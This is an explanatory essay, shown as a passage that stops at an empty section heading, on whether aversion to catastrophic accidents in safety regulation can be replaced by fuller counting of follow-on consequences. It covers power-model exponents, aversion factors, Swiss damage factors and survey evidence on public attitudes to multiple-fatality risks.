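# Can aversion to catastrophic risk be replaced by a fuller analysis of consequences?

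## Expected loss and extra weight for large accidents

Catastrophe aversion means preferring, of two risks that kill the same number of people on average, the one whose deaths are less concentrated in large accidents. Someone with this preference would rather see a hundred accidents with one death each than one accident with a hundred deaths. In the 1970s nuclear engineers started to argue that the public has this attitude, and some of them proposed safety rules that gave extra weight to large accidents. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have since argued over whether the extra weight belongs in such rules or only makes up for harms that the analysis left out.

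The dispute starts from a standard measure called expected loss, which is the sum of a risk's possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If an accident at a chemical plant kills 100 people once in 100 years on average, the plant has a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths each year, so its expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 death a year. A road where exactly one person dies every year has the same expected loss.

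Risk neutrality means ranking options by that number alone, and a risk-neutral regulator has no preference between making the plant safe and making the road safe. This is ordinary practice in cost-benefit analysis. As Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, explain, the standard method multiplies the expected number of deaths by the "value of a statistical life", a figure for how much money people will trade against small changes in their own chance of dying. The US Environmental Protection Agency's figure was about $8 million when they wrote. Removing either danger would then be worth about $8 million a year, with no premium for the plant. (A risk-neutral regulator may still spend a great deal on the plant. She just won't spend more on it than on the road.)

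### Spread at equal expected loss

To define what a catastrophe-averse person prefers, Rheinberger and Treich compare the whole range of possible death tolls. They call one risk more catastrophic than another if its possible tolls are more spread out around the same average. They set no threshold above which an accident becomes a catastrophe, and they consider only the number of deaths, not whether the deaths share a cause or a place.

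Their example has two travellers, the US President and Vice President, who must attend the same ceremony. Each plane has a chance *p* of crashing and killing everyone aboard. With *p* set at 1 in 10 (absurdly high, but it keeps the numbers readable) the outcomes are these:

| Deaths | Chance if they share a plane | Chance if they fly separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − *p* = 0.90 | (1 − *p*)² = 0.81 |
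| 1 | 0 | 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.18 |
| 2 | *p* = 0.10 | *p*² = 0.01 |
| Expected deaths | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The right-hand column, for separate planes, shows a 0.18 chance of exactly one death. Moving half of that probability to "nobody dies" and half to "both die" gives the column for the shared plane. The average number of deaths stays the same because the two moves cancel out. Economists call such a change a mean-preserving spread. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the option without the spread (separate planes), catastrophe acceptance is a preference for the option with it, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference between them. The plant is likewise a mean-preserving spread of the road. The road causes one certain death, and shifting 99% of the probability to zero deaths and 1% to a hundred deaths gives the probabilities for the plant.

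The formal definition uses concave functions, whose graphs are straight or bend downwards. A distribution of deaths *d* is more catastrophic than another, *d′*, if the expected value of *f*(*d*) is no higher than that of *f*(*d′*) for every concave function *f*. Because rising and falling straight lines both count as concave, the two distributions must have the same average number of deaths.

This test cannot rank every pair of risks with the same average. A coin toss between 0 and 4 deaths has an average of 2, as does a risk with a 91% chance of 2 deaths, an 8% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of 10. The coin toss has the larger variance (the usual statistical measure of spread), but only the other risk can kill ten people. Neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so catastrophe aversion alone does not rank them. Catastrophe aversion also differs from a rule of avoiding the worst case,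 because a catastrophe-averse person also considers the chances of the second-worst and third-worst outcomes.

### The power model and the aversion factor

In the 1981 report *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, UCLA engineers Griesmeyer and Okrent gave one reason to consider more than expected loss: a society can usually plan for large, fairly constant yearly losses, but it might not recover from a large catastrophe. Some of the earlier safety proposals they reviewed treated one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, while others limited only the average number of deaths over time.

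*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) reports that most proposals for the extra weight used a power model, in which the social cost of *N* deaths in a single accident is proportional to *N*^α. The model is risk neutral when α is 1. When α is above 1, social cost grows faster than the death toll, so large accidents get extra weight per death, while an α below 1 gives them less.

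For the plant, the yearly weight is the chance of the accident times its social cost, 0.01 × 100^α:

- at α = 1 it is 1 death a year, the same as the road;
- at α = 1.2 the accident counts as about 251 deaths, which makes about 2.5 a year;
- at α = 2 it counts as 10,000 deaths, or 100 a year;
- at α = 3 it counts as a million deaths, or 10,000 a year.

The road stays at 1 throughout, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

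The aversion factor is the multiplier that raises an accident's weight above its direct loss. In the power model it equals *N*^α divided by *N*, that is, *N*^(α − 1). With α at 1.2 the factor is about 1.6 for an accident with 10 deaths, 2.5 for one with 100 and 4 for one with 1,000. With α at 2 it is simply the death toll itself. (Some regulatory formulas use the same term for something else. Rheinberger and Treich describe one in which the factor multiplies the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and the analyst adds the product to the expected number of deaths. With a factor of 2 the plant would score about 21 and the road 1.)

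A factor that grows with the size of the accident does not quite guarantee catastrophe aversion. Suppose a rule scores one death as 1, two deaths as 4 and three deaths as 6.3, where a higher score is worse. The score per death rises from 1 to 2 to 2.1, so the rule ranks three separate single deaths as better than one accident that kills three. But it also ranks an even chance of one death or three, with an average score of 3.65, as better than two certain deaths, which score 4. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the gamble has the wider spread. The power model avoids this oddity because, for any α above 1, each further death adds more to the score than the one before. Still, the aversion in safety rules is a weaker attitude than risk aversion as decision theory defines it, and *Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, another report from the same university, reaches the same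 conclusion.

### Where the exponents came from

Published values for the exponent vary widely. Okrent and Griesmeyer proposed 1.2, the physicist Richard Wilson 2, and Joseph Ferreira and Louis Slesin 3. The yearly weight of the plant in the example differs by a factor of about 4,000 between the lowest and highest of these values.

An exponent of 1.2 came closest to official use. In October 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sent the commission a trial set of safety goals with what it considered a small element of risk aversion. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee wanted to give reactor operators an incentive to reduce the catastrophic potential of accidents. It applied the exponent only to early deaths and counted later cancer deaths one for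 one. It tentatively set a spending limit of $5 million per "equivalent" early death averted. The limit for averting an accident with 100 early deaths would then be about $1.26 billion, compared with $500 million without the exponent.

One could try to measure α, rather than choose it, by looking up how often accidents of each size happen. If large accidents are rarer than their size alone would lead one to expect, the difference may show how much more society minds them. In *Use of risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, Griesmeyer, Simpson and Okrent reported that accident statistics and opinion surveys both point to an aversion to large accidents, but they noted that using the statistics this way assumes that the record "in some way" reflects what society prefers.

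Griesmeyer and Okrent gave reasons to distrust that assumption. The method assumes that people accepted past risks and will accept similar ones in future, and that they knew what those risks were. Neither assumption is generally true. The level of a risk also depends on how aware the public is of the hazard, how easy and cheap it is to control, and the relative political power of the people who benefit and the people who bear the danger. If dam failures are rare, for instance, that may be because dams are easy to inspect. A curve fitted to the failure statistics would then reflect the cost of inspection and be little evidence of how averse people are to floods. This objection seems strong, and it suggests that the exponents are policy choices. That reading fits the reactor committee's stated purpose, which was to create an incentive, though its exponent of 1.2 created only a mild one.

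### Three things called risk aversion

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from writers using "risk aversion" to mean a pattern of behaviour, a way of valuing losses or an attitude to chance.

As a description of behaviour, aversion to catastrophic risk means that people or governments do more about large accidents than expected loss would justify. The NRC used the idea in this sense in 1975, when it observed that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even if the small ones did far more harm in total. If that is correct, the reason may be that people overestimate the chance of a disaster, distrust the company that runs the plant, or expect further harm after the first deaths. Their behaviour does not by itself give a regulator a reason to do the same.

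In economics the phrase usually refers to the shape of a utility function, which scores outcomes so that a decision-maker can average the scores, weighted by probability. If each additional death lowers the score by more than the previous one did, the function curves, and a risk with more widely spread outcomes gets a worse average score than one with the same expected number of deaths. The power model with α above 1 works this way. It leaves the probabilities unchanged, so all the aversion comes from the claim that the hundredth death in an accident is worse than the first, which anyone using the model needs to justify.

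A person can also dislike risk itself. She may think each death is equally bad, however many people die, and still prefer 50 certain deaths to a coin toss between none and 100.

Choices between gambles do not separate the last two attitudes, because both lead to a preference for the 50 certain deaths. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that conventional measures of risk attitude confound how strongly a person feels about the consequences with how she feels about taking risks, and they set out to separate the two formally. One way to tell them apart is to ask her whether going from 50 deaths to 100 is worse than going from none to 50, when both changes are certain. If she says yes, her scale of losses bends. If she says they are equally bad but still turns down the coin toss, the bend cannot explain her refusal, which reflects an attitude to risk instead. The distinction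 matters for whether a fuller analysis could remove the aversion, because the reason for the bend may be a consequence that someone can list, whereas a dislike of gambling might remain however complete the list.

None of these is loss aversion, a term from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, though catastrophe aversion is also called "large-loss aversion." Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so that losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. The plant and the road involve no gains, so a person could be strongly loss-averse and have no view about which is worse. Prospect theory tends to imply the opposite of catastrophe aversion, because its curve for losses flattens as the losses grow.

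### Direct and follow-on consequences

So far the arithmetic has included only deaths in the accident itself, but real accidents cause other losses too. Suppose a commuter train derails, killing 30 people, injuring 100 and wrecking two carriages and a stretch of track. These are the direct consequences, meaning the harm that the accident itself causes.

Then the line closes for a month. Some passengers drive to work instead, and a few of them die on the road. Other passengers never return to the railway, and the operator cuts services to make up for the lost fares. The safety authority orders slower running on every similar line in the country, which delays thousands of travellers each day. It also orders a new braking system, which prevents two more derailments over the next twenty years. These are all follow-on consequences (also called indirect, second-order or follow-up consequences),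 meaning losses or gains that the accident or its direct consequences cause later. Their size does not necessarily rise with the number of deaths. A derailment that killed nobody might have closed the line for just as long and led to the same order for new brakes.

Expected loss should include follow-on consequences as well as direct ones, and counting them requires no aversion. If the plant's accident also led to later losses that society regards as equal to another 150 deaths, the total would be equivalent to 250 deaths. At an annual chance of 1 in 100, the expected loss would be 2.5 a year, almost exactly the weight that the power model gives to the 100 direct deaths alone at α = 1.2. This match would not be a coincidence to Slovic and colleagues, who argued that models based only on *N* should be replaced by models that trace what an accident is likely to lead to.

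## The claim that aversion stands in for missing consequences

Slovic and colleagues wanted to abandon models based only on the death toll, *N*, rather than improve the exponent, because *N* is often a poor guide to an accident's consequences. A small accident can do an industry great harm if people take it as a warning of worse to come. They called this its signal value. A crash that kills fifty people may change very little if everyone already understands the danger. A rule based only on *N* can underrate the small accident and overrate the crash, whatever exponent it uses.

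In *Preferences, utility and risk perception in engineering decision making*, the engineers Maes and Faber (2007) made a narrower claim about the nonlinear (curved) utility functions that engineers sometimes adopt when they feel that expected loss understates large accidents. Their basic premise is that the risk aversion in such functions "can almost always be explained" by consequences that the analysis leaves out. These are losses that only extreme events cause, such as excessive business losses, damage to a reputation and other "so-called intangible losses." They add that the omission may be voluntary or involuntary. A chemical company might know that an explosion would ruin its reputation but leave this out because nobody can agree on a price, or it might never have considered what its customers would do without its products.

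The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an association of structural engineers, took up the subject at about the same time, in a background document on utility, preferences and risk perception for its *Risk Assessment in Engineering* (2008).

The replacement claim combines an explanation, that catastrophe aversion reflects uncounted follow-on consequences, with a recommendation to count them and drop the aversion. One can accept either without the other. A regulator might agree that people dislike large accidents because of what comes afterwards, and still find a simple factor the easiest way to allow for those consequences. Another might think that people are simply horrified by mass death, but still refuse to let that horror affect the budget.

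Maes and Faber tie the missing consequences to the size of the loss, so a function of *N* that curves upwards could in principle stand in for them. Slovic and colleagues think that much of the aftermath depends on other things, such as how familiar the technology is. If they are right, no function of *N* alone can stand in for the missing consequences.

### Why the two methods can give the same ranking

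Let *x* be the direct loss from an accident, in any unit, and let *h*(*x*) be the average follow-on loss after a direct loss of that size. The total is then *x* + *h*(*x*), and a risk-neutral analyst chooses the option with the lowest expected total. Someone who watches her choices but records only *x* may conclude that she is averse to large accidents. Per unit of direct loss, she gives an accident a weight of

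(*x* + *h*(*x*)) / *x* = 1 + *h*(*x*)/*x*,

which is an aversion factor whenever *h*(*x*) grows faster than *x*.

Follow-on losses justify aversion to every mean-preserving spread of direct losses only if they accelerate, so that each further unit of direct loss adds more follow-on loss than the one before. If follow-on losses are always half the direct loss, every option's total loss is 1.5 times its direct loss and the ranking stays the same. If every accident brings the same follow-on loss, a full account favours fewer, larger accidents over many small ones with the same total deaths. Suppose each accident closes a railway line for a month, which society regards as equal to five deaths. A hundred accidents with one death each then bring a total loss equal to 600 deaths, while one accident with a hundred deaths brings a loss equal to 105. An analyst who left out the closures would be too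 lenient towards the small accidents.

The derivation also works in reverse. Take any curve *v*(*x*) that an averse regulator uses to score losses, and define *h*(*x*) as *v*(*x*) − *x*. A risk-neutral analyst who believes in a follow-on loss of exactly that size will make the same choices as the regulator. For the power model the implied follow-on loss is *N*^α − *N*, so each of the published exponents amounts to a statement about the aftermath of an accident. For one with 100 deaths, at $8 million per death, the statements are these:

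- at α = 1.2, follow-on losses equal to about 151 deaths, or $1.2 billion;
- at α = 2, losses equal to 9,900 deaths, or $79 billion;
- at α = 3, losses equal to 999,900 deaths, or $8 trillion.

It's easy to imagine an industrial accident whose aftermath costs a billion dollars, but eight trillion is more than Japan produces in a year. Translating the exponent into dollars therefore shows that anyone who defends an exponent of 3 for ordinary accidents needs a reason other than follow-on consequences.

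### An example with two options

Suppose a company has two options. Option A has a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing $10 million, and option B has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing $100 million. Both have an expected direct loss of $1 million a year. Suppose also that any loss above $50 million has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a further loss of $80 million, because the company can no longer pay its suppliers and some of them fail.

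The average further loss is 0.5 × 80 = 40, so B's expected loss is 0.01 × (100 + 40) = 1.4 a year. A never crosses the threshold, so its expected loss is still 1.0 a year. A risk-neutral analyst therefore prefers A, which looks like catastrophe aversion to someone who sees only the direct losses.

An observer could try to describe her choice with the power model. In that model B scores 10^(α − 1) times as much as A, and the ratio comes to 1.4 when α is about 1.15. The ranking and the ratio are then right but the amounts are wrong. At that exponent A scores 1.4 and B about 1.96, because the model also raises the weight of a $10 million loss, which brings no further loss at all. That matters as soon as the company asks how much to spend on prevention. (A factor with no fixed formula could do better, since a factor of 1 for the smaller loss and 1.4 for the larger one gives both amounts correctly.)

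Even this better factor gives the wrong answer when the company changes what happens after the accident. Suppose the company arranges emergency credit that cuts the chance of the further loss from 50% to 25%. B's expected cost falls from 1.4 to 0.01 × (100 + 20) = 1.2, so the credit is worth up to $200,000 a year. An analyst who multiplies the direct loss by a fixed 1.4 still gets 1.4 and values the credit at zero, because it affects neither the explosion nor its probability.

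She may also buy the wrong thing. Suppose sprinklers would cut the direct loss from $100 million to $90 million. The true cost falls from 1.4 to 0.01 × (90 + 40) = 1.3, a saving of 0.1. With the factor of 1.4, the saving appears to be 0.14, so she would choose the sprinklers over the credit, although the credit really saves twice as much as they do.

Such choices come up in structural design. In his doctoral thesis *Applied Decision-Making in Civil Engineering*, which Faber examined, Oliver Kübler (2006) set out a framework for counting socioeconomic consequences along with direct ones, using business interruption as his example. He found that including socioeconomic consequences can be crucial for identifying the best decision. This supports the recommendation to count them, but it doesn't show why people were averse to catastrophic risk in the first place.

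In the same example, a full account of consequences can also favor the option that a catastrophe-averse person would reject. A certain loss of 60 and a coin toss between losses of 20 and 100 have the same average, so a catastrophe-averse person takes the certain loss. But 60 is already over the threshold, so the total loss is 60 + 40 = 100. The coin toss leads to a total loss of either 20 or 140, which averages 80. The risk-neutral analyst therefore chooses the coin toss, because it gives her an even chance of staying under the threshold. Follow-on losses that start abruptly at some size can make her look averse in one choice and reckless in the next, and no power model with α above 1 will describe both choices.

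### Objections to weighting accidents by size

Faber returned to the subject with Matthias Schubert and Jack Baker, and the three engineers raised several objections to aversion factors. In one, they compare two disasters in central Europe. In June 1998 a high-speed train derailed near the German town of Eschede and killed 101 people. The summer before, floods along the Oder and neighbouring rivers had killed roughly as many. A factor that depends on the death toll is almost the same for both events. But the floods also drove more than a hundred thousand people from their homes and covered large areas of farmland, while the physical damage at Eschede was confined to a train, a bridge and some track.

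Some of that difference consists of direct consequences, such as flooded houses, so a factor based on deaths has to account for these too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the train accident and the flood each kill 100 people, and that the other losses are equal to 20 deaths for the train and 500 for the flood. The true totals would be 120 and 600, which are 1.2 and 6 times the number of deaths. Applying the average multiplier of 3.6 would put both events at 360, which is three times the true total for the train and far too low for the flood.

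Bohnenblust, Holthausen and Merz (2008) reached a similar conclusion in *Risikoaversion*, a study for Switzerland's civil protection office and natural hazards platform. They expected the right aversion function to be larger when the chosen measure leaves out more of the damage, since that damage then enters the assessment only through the aversion. They therefore thought that no single function could be correct for every use. They also pointed out that different hazards call for different measures of damage. A flood that kills few people can still be a very large event, so for such cases they proposed converting the scale of deaths into money before applying any factor.

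Another objection is that the result depends on whether deaths are counted by country or together. Suppose a flood kills 50 people on each side of a border, and each country assesses its own losses at α = 1.2. Each counts 50^1.2, or about 109, and the two assessments add up to 219. A joint commission would count 100^1.2, or 251, for the same flood. Its total is 15% higher only because it counts the deaths together, and at α = 2 it would be twice the sum of the separate assessments.

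A defender of aversion factors can reply that the combined disaster may really be worse than two separate ones, for instance because neither country can send rescue teams to the other. That is a good reason, but it is a follow-on consequence that an analyst can estimate directly. It doesn't justify a total that changes when only the way the losses are recorded changes. A full analysis also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. A national regulator may ignore the factories abroad that close for want of parts. Bohnenblust and colleagues observe that the choice of system boundaries is already a value judgement, with a large influence on the result. But when the consequences are listed, a reader can see that the foreign factories are missing.

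Faber, Schubert and Baker also objected that aversion factors give lives unequal value. With α at 1.2, a death among a hundred others counts about 2.5 times as much as a death alone, so a regulator should spend up to 2.5 times as much to protect a passenger on a full train as to protect the same person driving alone. This objection will not persuade someone who has thought about her aversion to catastrophes and still holds it, because she accepts the unequal weights and may even see them as the purpose of the rule. It has more force against engineers who adopted the factor as a technical correction and never meant to value some victims more than others. A regulator using full analysis may also spend more on the train, but would justify the extra money by the losses to other people, such as commuters and staff, and would give every death the same weight.

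Their remaining objection, which the emergency credit illustrates, is that a factor doesn't show which measure would help, because it leaves out the steps by which a large loss leads to further losses.

Still, the three authors conceded that a factor calibrated to actual consequences can serve as a first approximation, which is consistent with the equivalence. If train accidents with about 100 deaths have, on average, follow-on losses one and a half times as large as the direct ones, multiplying the direct losses by 2.5 gives the right total for the average accident of that kind. That factor is wrong for accidents unlike the average and for measures that change the aftermath. Bohnenblust and colleagues largely agreed, and thought it sensible to set a pragmatic function for one measure of damage and certain important kinds of hazard.

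### A hidden loss can explain any preference

The reverse derivation makes the replacement claim look attractive, but it also risks making the claim untestable. For any curve that describes a regulator's preferences, some *h* reproduces them. A defender of the claim can say that a mildly averse regulator has a modest loss of public confidence in mind, and that an extremely averse one has an enormous loss in mind. If defenders may choose the hidden loss after seeing the preferences, no pattern of aversion to large losses could count against the claim.

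So the words "can almost always be explained" can be read trivially, as a fact about adding functions. To make a claim about the world, a supporter must measure *h* from evidence other than the choices it is meant to explain. She could add up insurance payments, company losses, traffic figures and repair costs after past accidents before comparing the result with how averse people or regulators are. The claim would then be testable. If it is true, people should be more averse to hazards with larger measured follow-on losses, and their aversion should shrink when they learn that someone has already counted those losses or that there won't be any. They should also be indifferent between two accidents with the same total cost, even if one killed far more people and the other did more damage later.

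The Swiss study comes closest to such a measurement because it separates the parts that older formulas had mixed. It uses a damage factor *f* for the way harm widens and grows out of proportion in large events, and a separate aversion factor φ for uncertainty about the probabilities, uncertainty about the damage, and attitude to risk in the narrow sense. To price a scenario, one multiplies its yearly probability by the number of deaths, by *f*, by φ and by the amount society will pay to prevent one death. The table gives the study's proposed values next to the factor from the power model. The two kinds of uncertainty share one column, and the combined figure is the product of the three columns before it.

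| Deaths | Damage factor *f* | Uncertainty | Attitude to risk | Combined | Power model, α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.15 | 3.2 | 26.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 49.9 | 15.8 |

Up to 100 deaths, the damage factor *f* matches the one that Okrent and Griesmeyer's exponent implies. This fits the replacement claim, since the follow-on losses alone account for all the aversion in their power model. Above 1,000 deaths, *f* levels off while the power model keeps rising, so the model would need some other justification in that range.

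The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bohnenblust and colleagues used evaluations of past events to estimate *f*, but they state that their proposals rest largely on their own judgement and are guided by existing methods. Okrent's was among the methods they had surveyed, so the match may owe more to the older formulas than to accident records. Also, *f* equals 1 for a single death by definition, so it leaves out any follow-on loss that occurs at the same rate in small accidents, which a full account would include.

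Their separation of *f* from φ still seems right. They argued that one can assess *f* largely objectively, on technical and economic grounds, and proposed moving it into the analysis of damage while keeping the attitude to risk in the later step of evaluating the results. A regulator who follows this division can at least say which part of her factor new accident data could correct.

### Four premises

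The replacement claim holds only if large accidents have follow-on consequences, these consequences grow faster than the direct loss, analysts can estimate them, and no justified aversion remains once they are counted.

Hardly anyone disputes that accidents have follow-on consequences, but it is less certain that these grow faster than the accident itself. Bohnenblust and colleagues argue that emergency services have plans for small events, especially regular ones, whereas a disaster overwhelms these routines, affects more and more of the economy and costs disproportionately more to repair. This is plausible for floods and earthquakes, but less so for the industries that Slovic and colleagues had in mind, where a minor accident may set off most of the reaction that a major one would. The closed railway line showed that such a pattern can even reverse the result. Analysts therefore need to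 check for this growth in each hazard, and a full analysis may give less weight to some large accidents as well as more to others.

The larger and rarer an event is, the harder its consequences are to estimate, because analysts have less experience to draw on and must rely more on models or expert intuition. The Swiss authors give this as a reason for their uncertainty factor, which raises the weight of a 100-death accident by half. A supporter of replacement would prefer to include the uncertainty in the estimate itself. If the follow-on loss is equally likely to be 20 or 200, she enters the average, 110, and adds nothing further. That works when she can list the possibilities and give them probabilities. If she can't, the extra factor may account for uncertainty that her estimate leaves out, though its exact value is then hard to justify.

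Bohnenblust and colleagues reject the premise that no justified aversion remains. They hold that no analysis, however detailed, can produce a decision free of value judgements, and they would keep their factor for attitude to risk even if *f* were perfect. That factor is 1.8 at 100 deaths. They admit that nobody can determine it objectively, and say that in theory a well-informed group representing the population should choose it, though for practical reasons they proposed the values themselves.

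The reasons they give for the remaining factor are mixed, however. One is the special responsibility of people who make decisions far outside the range of statistical experience. Another is that decision-makers want to avoid catastrophes because of their psychological and social effects, which are follow-on consequences. A supporter of the replacement claim can fairly ask to move these effects into *f*, where someone could try to measure them, and would expect the 1.8 to fall as a result. The authors also cite studies in which most people are risk averse about very unlikely losses, and more so as the potential loss grows. But for deaths, Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

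Counting every such effect would not settle the argument. In the example, B's full loss of 1.4 is still an average over a 99% chance of losing nothing, a 0.5% chance of losing 100 and a 0.5% chance of losing 180. Counting the further loss has made the worst outcome worse and the distribution more spread out. A risk-neutral analyst is indifferent between B and an option that loses exactly 1.4 every year. Someone who disliked B for its concentrated losses will probably prefer the steady loss, and she can do so while agreeing with every estimate in the analysis.

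## Whether people dislike large accidents as such

Researchers have tested whether people dislike large accidents as such by asking them to choose between risks described by little more than the number of deaths and the probabilities. The questions seldom mention follow-on consequences, such as ruined companies or frightened passengers, though respondents may still imagine them. If catastrophe aversion comes from these consequences, people should show little of it in their answers.

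Most surveys on this question find no aversion to large accidents as such. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results, of which 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion and three in no clear direction. The count probably overstates how willing people are to accept catastrophes, because some of the 13 come from choices that a risk-neutral person would also make.

### Small accidents or large ones

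Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students to choose between two safety rules. Rule A would save 30 lives a year by preventing accidents that kill one person each. Rule B would save an average of 27 lives a year by reducing the frequency of an accident that kills 300 people. Over 70% chose Rule A.

Because rule A saves three more lives a year, choosing it doesn't show that the students accept catastrophes, but it does rule out even mild aversion to them in most of the students. Rule B saves 27 lives a year by preventing an accident that kills 300 people about once in 11 years, or 0.09 times a year. The power model therefore values rule B at 0.09 × 300^α and rule A at 30, which are equal when α is about 1.02. At 1.2, the lowest published exponent, rule B is worth nearly three times as much as rule A, yet most of the students rejected it.

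When the researchers made the death toll uncertain, support for rule B rose from under 30% to about 43%, though most students still preferred rule A. One possible explanation for the rise is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that may lead people to concentrate on the worst case. But Rheinberger and Treich point out that in experiments people tend to seek ambiguity when they face losses or unlikely events, so it isn't clear how ambiguity would affect their choice.

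In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people more directly whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. 20% said the single accident was worse, and 67% said the separate accidents were. When asked where a safety budget should go, 23% chose to spend it on preventing large accidents.

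The same respondents did want the Underground to be safer than the roads, and their answers justified a substantial premium for preventing deaths there. Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed the whole premium to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of a large accident. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports two later surveys in which people put a higher value on preventing deaths caused by a failure of the rail system than on preventing those caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour. This may explain some of what looks like public aversion to catastrophes. Trains and aircraft can kill many people at once, but their passengers also have no control over them, so a regulator who sees only the demand for safety can easily mistake concern about control for aversion to large accidents.

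### Measuring the curve for deaths

Two research teams tried to measure the whole curve relating the number of deaths in an accident to how bad people think it is. Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006), in *Risk Preferences Regarding Multiple Fatalities*, studied 87 people in Sweden with professional or educational knowledge of risk and crisis management, using accidents with up to 1,000 deaths. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, tested lay people and hazard experts, using accidents with up to 100 deaths.

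Both used a tradeoff method. Suppose the interviewer describes a coin toss between 10 and 20 deaths, and asks the respondent to complete a second toss, between no deaths and some other number, so that the two are equally bad. She answers 34. For her, going from 20 deaths to 34 is then as bad as going from none to 10. The interviewer replaces the 20 with 34 and asks again, and she answers 50. The step from 34 to 50 is as bad as the step from 20 to 34, although it contains two more deaths. Each further death adds less to her score than the one before, whereas in a power model with α above 1 each further death adds more. A risk-neutral person would have answered 30 and then 40.

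Because both tosses have the same odds, her answers show how her scale of losses curves even if she misjudges the chances. In both studies, most people's scales curved the same way as hers.

Rheinberger also asked people to choose between road-safety options that varied the frequency of accidents and the number of deaths, which ranged from one to six a year. He estimated an exponent of 0.84, so an accident with six deaths counts about as much as 4.5 accidents with one death each. This estimate isn't good evidence about accidents with a thousand deaths, because nobody in the task considered one.

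### Certain deaths, gambles and fairness

Among the studies that compared a certain loss with a gamble, Rheinberger and Treich found only one that clearly supported aversion to large accidents. In that study, *Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked respondents to choose between two prospects for a group. Either one member, not yet identified, was certain to die, or every member faced a small independent risk, with one expected death in total. For a group of 100, each person's risk would be 1 in 100, giving a 37% chance of no deaths, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Of the 118 respondents, 100 preferred the option with one certain death.

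Keller and Sarin (1988), in *Equity in Social Risk*, repeated the test and got the opposite result, with 42 of 53 people preferring the gamble. The share choosing the certain death was 85% in the first test and 21% in the second. That difference is far too large to be chance, so something about the people or the wording must have mattered. Neither result is much evidence about attitudes to catastrophes, because the gamble kills four or more people less than 2% of the time.

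In another of Keller and Sarin's questions, a public health officer has too little serum for 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease. She can give everyone the same low dose, which leaves each with a 10% chance of dying, or give it all to the 50 northerners, which lowers their chance to 5% and leaves the 50 southerners at 15%. Both plans lead to 10 expected deaths. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. This choice counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses spread the possible death tolls more widely.

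The standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small for any respondent to have noticed. People did notice that the southerners got nothing. When Keller and Sarin asked which plan was fairer, the answers matched the choices almost perfectly. The near-unanimous result is therefore good evidence that people dislike abandoning a particular group, but almost no evidence about whether they dislike large accidents.

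Wording has a large effect as well. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leads to 400 certain deaths, and the other offers a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. With this wording, 78% chose the gamble. When they described the same programmes by the number of people saved (200 for certain, or a one-third chance of saving all 600), 72% chose the certain option. James Druckman (2001) later mentioned both the deaths and the survivors, and 43% chose the certain option, compared with 68% when he mentioned only the survivors and 23% when he mentioned only the deaths.

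This weakens the evidence on both sides. Someone who prefers certainty when outcomes are described as survivors, but a gamble when they are described as deaths, has no settled attitude to variation in the death toll that a regulator could adopt. The tradeoff studies described outcomes as deaths, which may explain part of their result.

More recent evidence from Japan gives less support to the idea that people accept catastrophes. Shimizu and Udagawa (2018), in *Is human life worth peanuts?*, gave 1,049 people a version of the disease problem in which one plan cures a third of the patients for certain and the other has a one-third chance of curing them all. They varied the size of the group and its relationship to the respondent. Each respondent saw one version and rated the two plans on a six-point scale. The table gives the share who leaned towards the gamble.

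| Patients | Described as lives saved | Described as lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| 600 strangers | 28% | 41% |
| 6 strangers | 37% | 52% |
| 6 friends | 39% | 55% |
| Family of 6 | 42% | 60% |

With 600 strangers, most respondents preferred the certain option whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost, whereas most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths. In an earlier national survey of 966 people by Shimizu and Udagawa, a smaller majority (about 55%) also preferred the certain option when the outcomes for a group of 6,000 were described as lives lost. So the usual preference for the gamble under that wording may not hold in every country.

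Shimizu and Udagawa explain the pattern by saying that people take greater risks for the lives that matter most to them. Another explanation is that people gamble because choosing the certain plan for their own family means accepting that four of its members will die. An experiment in *Compassion Fade* bears on this second explanation. About half the respondents chose an option that combined a chance of zero deaths with a high risk of 150 deaths, and many said the possibility of zero deaths attracted them. When the researchers added one identified victim to that option, the expected deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5, but the share choosing it fell to 34%. People may have been unwilling to doom someone they could picture, or they may have lost interest once a perfect outcome was impossible. Either motive could lead people to gamble in the disease problem without any preference for large death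 tolls.

### Where aversion does appear

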